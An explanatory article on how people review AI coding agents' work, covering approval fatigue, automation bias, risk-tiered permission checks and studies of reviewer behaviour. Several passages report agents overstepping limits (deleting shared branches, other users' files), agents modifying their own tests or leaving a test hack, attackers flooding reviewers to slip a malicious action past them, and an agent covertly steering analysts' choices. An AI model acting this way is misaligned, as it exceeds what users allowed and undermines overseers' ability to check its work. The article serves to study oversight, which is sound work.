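# Human review of AI agents' work: why reviewers accept it and how to record the decision

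## What a reviewer of an agent's work is asked to do

Human review of AI agents' work means requiring a person's approval before something an AI system has produced, or proposes to do, takes effect. Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, and returns a finished output or asks to take an action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide prepared for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The software around the language model, which the guide calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions. It can also contain checkpoints where the loop stops until a person approves. This arrangement is usually called human-in-the-loop review, and the person who decides whether to accept, correct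 or reject the agent's work is the reviewer.

Much of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are already common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up that put the figure at 59% in April 2026. Other professions are also taking on the reviewer's role. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift in the clinician's job from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", who accepts, rejects or revises a diagnosis or a patient message that a machine drafted.

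### One task from instruction to approval

GitHub, a site where programmers store code and check each other's changes, offers an agent called Copilot cloud agent. Suppose a developer wants an app to run faster. Following the steps in GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, the developer first asks the agent to look through the project's files for causes of slowness, then asks for a plan and sends corrections until the plan is acceptable. The agent then works alone on a branch, a separate line of the code where changes do not affect the main program. It edits files and can run automated tests on them. When it stops, the developer opens the diff, which shows every line added or removed, and either asks for refinements or creates a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the branch into the main program.

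In projects that require approvals, the developer who gave the agent the task cannot approve the resulting pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* specifies that another reviewer must approve it before anyone can merge it. That reviewer did not help shape the plan and has no prior knowledge of the change.

The reviewer can read the diff (the output itself), the agent's summary of what it changed and why, and its plan for the changes. According to GitHub, the session log shows which tools the agent used and its "internal monologue", and every commit (a saved batch of changes) links to that log. There may also be requests for permission that the agent made while working. Only the diff and the log's record of tool use are direct evidence of what happened. The agent generated the summary, plan and monologue about its own work, and they can be wrong.

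Few reviewers use all the information available to them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, twelve of them at a single large technology company. Although these developers used agents heavily, they rarely watched an agent while it ran, and most never sought out its reasoning. They mostly talked about reviewing the result afterwards. Among the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed a year later, only 20% reported logging or auditing agent actions. Plans get more attention, but they are hard to read well. *Waypoint* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing plans, points out that a plan can contain many changes and assumptions without any sign of which ones need the developer's attention.

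### Approving an action and accepting an output

Reviewers use the word "approve" for two different decisions, accepting a finished output and allowing an action the agent has not yet taken. The reviewer can read a finished output, run it, ask a colleague about it and, if it is code, usually undo it later. When the agent stops midway through a task and asks to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the reviewer has to predict what the command will do from a line or two of text.

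An action can have consequences that never show up in the output. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the resulting code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's own incident log, that a reviewer could not have caught by reading code, however carefully. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

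On GitHub's pull request page, a reviewer decides whether to accept an agent's change and, separately, whether to let automated jobs run on its code by pressing "Approve and run workflows". GitHub holds these jobs back by default because they can have access to secrets, and it tells reviewers to inspect the proposed changes before pressing the button.

A developer who carefully reviews an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61% of them also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the remaining developers the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. These are self-reports from a sample recruited online, so the exact percentages should be given little weight, but the same people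 answered both questions and the gap between their two habits is large. However, developers who inspected diffs skipped close review less often for four of the seven types of action in the survey, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, and those who checked edge cases skipped it less often for destructive commands.

According to usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan, unlike a permission request, invites users to reconsider what to build, so some of those rejections are probably changes of mind. Still, the rejection rate shows that users are able to turn down an agent's proposals.

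### Four outcomes and a formula

The reviewer accepts or rejects an agent's output, which may be sound or faulty. An output is faulty here if a fully informed reviewer would have rejected it, for example because it crashes or includes a change nobody asked for.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is sound** | The work takes effect as intended | Good work goes back, at a cost in delay and rework |
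| **Output is faulty** | Escaped error | Caught error |

Sending work back for correction counts as a rejection, and the corrected version is a new output that needs its own review. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found this tiring, because an agent told to fix one thing may alter several others.

An escaped error is a faulty output that passed review and took effect. The share of faulty outputs that a reviewer accepts is the miss rate. A reviewer could bring it down to zero by rejecting everything, so a miss rate means little unless one also knows how much sound work the reviewer sends back. The number of escaped errors follows from three quantities:

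escaped errors = N × p × m

The number of errors that escape review is N × p × m, where N is the number of outputs reviewed, p is the share of them that are faulty, and m is the share of faulty outputs that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them are faulty, and reviewers miss half of the faulty ones. Then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 errors escape. If a better agent produces only 0.5% faulty outputs, but reviewers relax and miss 80% of them, then 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 4 errors escape.

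An organisation that counts only its incidents will see a real improvement, from ten to four. But its reviewers now catch one faulty output, where they used to catch ten. Had they still missed only half of the faulty outputs, two or three errors would have escaped instead of four. The gain also depends on N staying the same. If the better agent leads the organisation to produce 2,500 outputs, ten errors will escape again. As an example of such growth, *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits went from a few hundred lines before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after.

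The formula weights all errors equally, so a wrong font size counts as much as a deleted database. A rise in m also doesn't prove that reviewers are trying less hard, because a better agent may have stopped making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones.

In practice, ordinary records also don't show m. A reviewer who never turned down sound work would accept 990 outputs in the first example and 999 in the second, and neither figure shows how many faulty ones got through. Claude Code's 97% approval rate doesn't show this either. If fewer than 3% of requests were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve more than 97%. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, which may well be right.

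Measuring m requires knowing in advance which items are faulty. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of about 86%. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and the company was making the case for an automated alternative, so the figure may overstate how careless people are with their own projects, but it is still far from zero.

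### Automation bias, complacency, approval fatigue and anchoring

Researchers have several names for the ways a reviewer comes to accept a faulty output. The terms overlap and authors use them loosely, so it helps to apply them to one hypothetical example. In this example, the agent writes in its summary of the faster app that all tests pass, but the session log records one test failing.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might see a failing test but merge the change anyway because they trust the agent's summary. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. A complacent reviewer might not open the log because the last forty pull requests were fine, and so miss any evidence in it that contradicts the summary.

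Approval fatigue is when reviewers who have seen many similar requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Repetition causes it, whereas complacency, which looks similar from the outside, comes from the agent's good track record. Approval fatigue can therefore affect a reviewer who does not trust the agent at all.

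Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement, and it can affect even a diligent reviewer. If the agent proposes to fix the slow app by storing results for reuse, a reviewer who reads the proposal before considering the problem independently will tend to ask whether the storing was done properly, and may never ask whether a different fix would have been better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises research finding that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

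*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, notes that researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, and explains both in terms of attention. It finds that complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. The distinctions are still useful because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. For instance, reducing the number of permission requests should help with fatigue, but it does not reduce anchoring.

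The same review distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the system suggested it, such as merging a faulty change that the agent recommended. An error of omission is failing to do something because the system didn't prompt it, such as not looking for a password left in the code because the agent's security check raised no warning. Both result in escaped errors, but omissions are harder to notice afterwards because there was no bad suggestion to identify.

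### An old worry, and what agents add to it

The worry is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator watched them. Designers tended to regard people as unreliable and to automate whatever they could. That left the operator to monitor the computers and do the tasks nobody had worked out how to automate.

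Bainbridge gives several reasons not to rely on a human monitor. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, however motivated they are. They will not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not make them pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. The skills they would need in an emergency fade with disuse.

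The most fundamental objection is that the operator cannot know whether the computer's decisions are right. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check the computer's work. The computer decides faster, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asks whose decision should prevail when the two disagree, if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, and concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task". One solution, on this account, is for the computer to decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

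Some of this does not apply to someone reviewing a pull request. A plant operator has to judge in real time, whereas a code reviewer can take an afternoon, run the program and try to break it. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Reid and colleagues observe that software suits agents because programs can verify much of the output and errors surface quickly. They contrast this with law, where a qualified practitioner has to verify the work. A reviewer of an agent's legal memo is therefore closer to Bainbridge's operator than a code reviewer is.

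In other respects the agent's reviewer is worse off. Mitchell and colleagues trace how the job has grown since older predictive systems, when the reviewer had one output to check, such as a risk score, and one question to ask about it. Systems that generate text or code produce open-ended work, often with no single correct answer to compare it against. Agents also take a long chain of intermediate steps, faster than anyone can read them, and a mistake early in the chain carries through to everything after it. For example, an agent may call a tool that does not exist or misreport what a real one returned. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* adds that agents fill in whatever the instructions left unclear and may modify their own tests, in which case a passing test is weaker evidence than it appears.

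In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, 55% had difficulty with large changes spread over many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues attributed some of this difficulty to not having written the code themselves. Their understanding of it stayed superficial, and even a small later change took them a long time.

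One response is to remove the human reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) declares in its subtitle that coding agents supersede human inspection. Something like this has already begun with the approval of actions. In August 2026 Anthropic started making an automated check the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the user sees a permission request only when the agent cannot find another way forward. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for changes to high-stakes production infrastructure.

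## Why checking declines when the agent is usually right

Suppose a reviewer checks a new agent's first thirty outputs by opening every diff, running the program and reading the session log. All thirty are sound. The checks took hours and changed nothing, so the reviewer expects little from the next one and begins to skim, reading the agent's summary and glancing at the files that look important. This is complacency, which the reviewer could defend as a conclusion from the agent's record. Skimming finds no problems either, partly because the agent is good and partly because skimming misses things. Some weeks later, the reviewer is approving familiar kinds of requests without reading them, despite never having decided to stop checking. This is approval fatigue.

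An error the reviewer overlooks looks to them like a sound output, so the agent's record can seem better than it is. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 participants spent 40 minutes monitoring three automated search feeds that failed only twice, once by missing a target and once by raising a false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm, probably because a false alarm puts something on the screen to disagree with. Participants who didn't notice the failures came to trust the system more, while those who noticed them came to trust it less. A reviewer who has begun to skim can therefore come to trust an agent more because they missed its errors.

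### Experiments on automation that rarely fails

The experiment in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, established complacency as a measurable effect. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

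After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant-reliability automation was consistently poor, so predictability seems to have dulled attention as much as any record of success. The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability.

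That second result fits the explanation in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for attention. Sibley and colleagues' result is less reassuring about people who only monitor, since two thirds of their participants overlooked the missed target even though monitoring was their job. But the three feeds also competed for attention, and one missed target per person is a limited measure.

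Most reviewers of agents resemble the busy participants in the 1993 study, because permission requests arrive while they are doing something else. But these experiments lasted hours at most and had participants watch displays, so they are weak evidence about what happens to someone who reads code for months.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

A second line of research covers searches for rare targets, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. Its main finding, the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% in experiments that made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

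Their meta-analysis combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a condition in which targets appeared in about half of trials with one in which they appeared in 1–30%, most often 2–5%. It measures sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (a standardised difference of 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). It had a very large effect on the criterion (−1.80), making people more inclined to answer "nothing there".

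If the same holds for agents' work, a reviewer who sees few faults can still notice an odd-looking line of code, but now wants more proof before sending the work back. Professional searchers showed no reliably different pattern from novices, so expertise is unlikely to prevent this.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can mean that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. Participants who were told after every trial whether they had been right also shifted further, because they mostly learned that there had been nothing to find. Immediate feedback is usually rare in code review, and Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces like that.

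Researchers have disagreed about how easy the misses are to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traced many of them to haste. People had got used to answering "no" quickly, and they often corrected their last answer when allowed to. The same option would help in software, where a reviewer can withdraw an approval before the change goes live. Later attempts to reduce the effect have mostly been disappointing, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which also cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Probe trials resemble planted errors, the known faults that some organisations slip into a review queue.

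### When a full check pays

Checking less may still be reasonable, because checking takes time and a reviewer who examined every line from a nearly perfect agent would waste most of the day.

Let p be the chance that an output is faulty, as in the formula for escaped errors, and let d be the chance that a full check finds the fault. L is the loss if the fault escapes and c is the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss on each output is p × L. With a check, the organisation pays c and still loses L whenever the check fails to find a fault, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is worth making when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

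p × d × L > c

If a check costs $10 and finds 60% of faults, and a missed fault costs $2,000, checking saves more than it costs when the share of outputs with a fault is above 10 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.8%. If 2% of an agent's outputs have faults, every output is worth checking, since each $10 check saves $24 on average. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the same check saves only $6 on average, which is less than it costs.

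Reviewers rarely choose between a full check and nothing, though. Suppose that a skim costs $1 and finds 20% of faults. The average net gain per output is then:

| Fault rate | Full check ($10, finds 60%) | Skim ($1, finds 20%) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$14.00 | +$7.00 | Full check |
| 0.5% | −$4.00 | +$1.00 | Skim |
| 0.1% | −$8.80 | −$0.60 | Approve unread |

On these made-up but plausible figures, skimming is the best policy for any fault rate between 0.25% and about 1.1%. So some reviewers who skim are responding sensibly to a better agent, although skimming is commonly criticized as irrational.

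The calculation requires the reviewer to know p, and a reviewer who skims will underestimate it for the same reason Sibley and colleagues' participants did. It also treats the organisation as one person, but the reviewer spends the ten minutes and someone else usually bears most of the $2,000. A reviewer who weighs only their own time and losses will therefore stop checking well before the organisation would want.

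Rare, very large losses change the answer more. Suppose the fault rate is still 0.5%, at which skimming was the better choice, but one fault in a hundred costs $1 million, for example because it deletes customer records, while the rest still cost $2,000. The average loss per fault rises from $2,000 to $11,980. The threshold for a full check falls to about 0.14%, and each $10 check now saves about $36. Yet a reviewer would meet the million-dollar fault only once in 20,000 outputs, or once in 400 working days at 50 outputs a day, so almost all of their experience would suggest that skimming is the better choice.

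Even then, the case for a full check depends on whether the reviewer can find the costly fault. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied search performance over millions of trials and found that people are especially prone to miss exceedingly rare items. If d falls to 0.1 for the costly faults and stays at 0.6 for the others, the saving drops from $36 to about $11, barely more than the check costs. General vigilance is a poor defence against such rare disasters. A narrow rule that stops any command to delete customer records costs almost nothing per output and works equally well however rare those commands are.

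### How reviewers change with experience of agents

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the best long-run data on how people review agents' code. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. From the first half of each reviewer's history to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

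In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell instead, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the projects had not simply become more lenient. The agents' pull requests had not become noticeably smaller either. Reviewers' median response time did rise, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to requests waiting in a queue.

The researchers consider three explanations: that reviewers had sensibly learned to trust the agents, that a growing backlog wore them down, or that they had started approving out of habit. They lean towards habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose the most also tended to cut back most on comments. But fewer comments could also reflect well-founded trust. Reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code attracts fewer comments, and by the calculation above, a reviewer with good reason to trust an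 agent *should* inspect its work less closely. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval and the calendar date did not, which counts against the idea that the agents were just improving month by month. Still, the study did not measure code quality, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot separate habit from well-founded trust.

The signs of habit are stronger for permission requests. Anthropic's engineering account of automatic checking reported that users approved 93% of permission requests in Claude Code, and the rate had reached 97% by August 2026. In the company's experiment with paid testers, testers refused the planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Better agents cannot explain that drop, since the command was just as dangerous late in the session.

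Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets it run some shell commands without asking. Most of those rules covered interpreters such as Python. An agent can put nearly any command inside a Python script, so these rules allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

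### Neglect or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

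Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff fit this explanation. Between August and December 2025, their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The explanation is also plausible because approving dozens of harmless steps takes a lot of attention and prevents very little.

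The same figures could also reflect neglect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and an increase from 5% to 9% still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions also don't show that anyone was watching for danger. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who reach 750 sessions are also heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

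Which account is right probably depends on how the agent fails. Someone who glances at the screen every few minutes can notice an agent rewriting the wrong module and stop it before it does much harm. But a deletion or a leaked password takes only a second, and watching can't reverse it. On Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, though Claude also made that judgement and could not see what happened afterwards. Moving from approving actions to watching the agent is reasonable for the other 99%, as long as something else stops the irreversible ones.

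### Asking less often

If reviewers' attention declines with use, the obvious remedy is to ask them to review only the requests that matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user approved a prompt that gave no useful idea of what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script.

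Designers can begin by ranking actions by how much damage they could do and how easily someone could undo it. Claude Code's automatic mode, as Anthropic describes it, sorts them into three tiers:

- Reading and searching files, which changes nothing, goes ahead without any check.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later with version control, the software that keeps earlier copies of the code.
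- Shell commands, web requests and anything outside the project folder go to an automated classifier.

The same ranking works with a human in place of the classifier. It reduces the number of requests and raises the share that are dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of which are dangerous, and simple rules approve 900 of the harmless ones. The reviewer then sees only the other 100, of which 5% are dangerous instead of 0.5%. If the research on rare targets applies here, that higher rate alone should make the reviewer more willing to reject requests.

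Reviewers can also save attention by approving a plan or a batch of similar edits instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how existing products handle this and treats how much the user approves at once as a separate design choice, alongside what triggers a request and which answers the user can give. Some products let the user edit an action before approving it or attach comments, so a doubtful reviewer has options besides yes and no.

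Grouping related requests can help reviewers notice a danger they would miss by looking at each request alone. An agent might read a password file, write its contents into a document and then publish the document, and each step could pass as routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for such cases that links a request to the earlier actions and shows their combined effect. But careless grouping can hide the publishing step among twenty harmless ones, so anything irreversible should keep its own request.

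Reviewers have limited attention. Each request takes time and can reduce the care they give to later ones, so a request that is worth making on its own can still make the whole session less safe.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026) tries to quantify that last idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, without using human reviewers. Language models play three reviewers to test how far they agree on what is risky, and a formula represents a reviewer who gets tired.

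Turan wrote a list of 125 actions an agent might take, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. A guard, which is software that decides which actions a person should review, scored each action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold went ahead, and the rest went to the reviewer.

The three model reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one considered 45 safe. Human colleagues might agree more or less, but the result suggests that any ranking of requests by risk depends on the risk tolerance of whoever makes it.

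For the tiring reviewer, Turan assumed a chance r of catching a dangerous action that depends on ℓ, the number of requests already reviewed:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at request 65. Turan then varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them pass or because the reviewer was tired.

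| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, showing the reviewer every action was worse than showing only some. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

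As Turan states, the general shape of these results follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation also shows that the loss can be large under moderate assumptions. The 64% figure is not a suitable target because it comes from one small list of difficult actions, a guard that judged them poorly, and a reviewer who never takes a break.

The reviewer in Turan's formula starts out perfect, but in Anthropic's experiment, which offers a rough comparison with real people, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. Developers working on their own projects may do better, but if their rate is close to that, asking less often will prevent further decline without making the first few reviews good. To make those reviews good, the requests have to be easier to judge.

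### Relying on a filter for the rest

The main objection to asking less often is that unreviewed actions then depend on an automatic checker, and these checkers make serious mistakes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used coding agents on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of them. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without specifying whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

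Anthropic found the same weakness in its own tests. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In these misses, it had usually labelled the action as dangerous but treated a loosely related remark as consent. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually examines every action.

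The reply is that few people examine every action, so the filter should be compared with the reviewers an organisation actually has. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, and its performance stayed level as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

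The experiment gives little support for keeping human review alongside the classifier as an extra safeguard. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding reviewers who click through almost everything would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The miss rate was 11% in that experiment and 54–93% in the independent one, probably because the types of action differed. The paid testers and the classifier faced commands that were obviously dangerous. Deleting a colleague's old files, however, looks like ordinary tidying and is wrong only because the user never meant to allow it. A filter can recognise a destructive command without help, but it has to infer what the user intended, which the user already knows. The few requests that still reach a person are therefore best used for questions about intent, such as whether "old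 branches" includes the ones on the shared server. Users can also settle some of these questions in advance by stating, when they assign the task, which files, branches and accounts the agent may touch.

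## How the agent's own account steers the reviewer

Even a reviewer who has plenty of time, reads everything and is willing to reject work can accept something they should have questioned. In the example of the developer who wanted a faster app, the agent reports that pages now load in 0.4 seconds instead of two because the app stores results for reuse, and that all 40 tests pass. The reviewer reads the diff, runs the app, times several pages and also gets 0.4 seconds. The agent's summary is true, but the agent timed repeat visits, and first visits are as slow as before. The tests check that a stored page matches the original, but not what happens when the original changes.

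This reviewer checked the agent's answer but let the agent decide what "faster" meant, which fix to consider and which figures to report. A reviewer who starts from the agent's account will mostly check whether it is accurate. Looking for what it leaves out takes separate effort, and nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to do so.

### Plans, passing tests and good explanations

A plan, written before the work starts, describes what the agent intends to do. A reviewer who uses it as a checklist for the diff may overlook a change that isn't in the plan.

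A passing test is better evidence than the agent's own account, because something ran. But even a real test only shows that the program gave the expected result in the cases somebody thought to test. Some tests don't show even that. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted a test hack, which makes a test pass without the work behind it, in a project and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. The agent never copied the hack, but it never removed it either. A reviewer who relied on the test results from any of those runs would have relied partly on a test that proved nothing.

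Clear explanations make an agent's work easier to follow and easier to believe. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science assessment that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise were more likely to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, and as a result they finished less of the task. Twenty people are too few to estimate the size of the difference, but it makes sense that knowing the subject helps people spot invalid work.

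Expertise seems to help less against anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the estate agents' judgement as much as the students', even though the estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. If reviewers of AI agents are similar, asking them whether the AI agent influenced them will reveal little.

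### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin behind that post, tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, which about 40% of them had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), the board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4% but had not defined productivity. All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates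 what an intervention changed. Each of them had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes before and after joining (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms directly and adjust for their other differences |
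| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the service | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

Both options were defensible in every case, but each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points. With a threshold of 3–4%, the choices could determine whether the service appeared worth keeping.

For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices, and another determined which recommendation it would favour. The agent received its side in a hidden instruction. It had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

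Analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The trial's main measure was how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 percentage points (86 minus 14). If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72 of every 100 choices depended on which option the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those happened to match the agent's side.

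The agent often met no disagreement. In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German account of the paper, Cornelißen (2026) notes that in 77% of the choices, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of the choices, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The agent usually gave its view before analysts had taken a side, so the 60% is probably based on a few dozen choices at most, but the effect is much too large to be chance.

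The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Which side the agent favoured also had no clear effect on how often analysts recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110). With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on either outcome.

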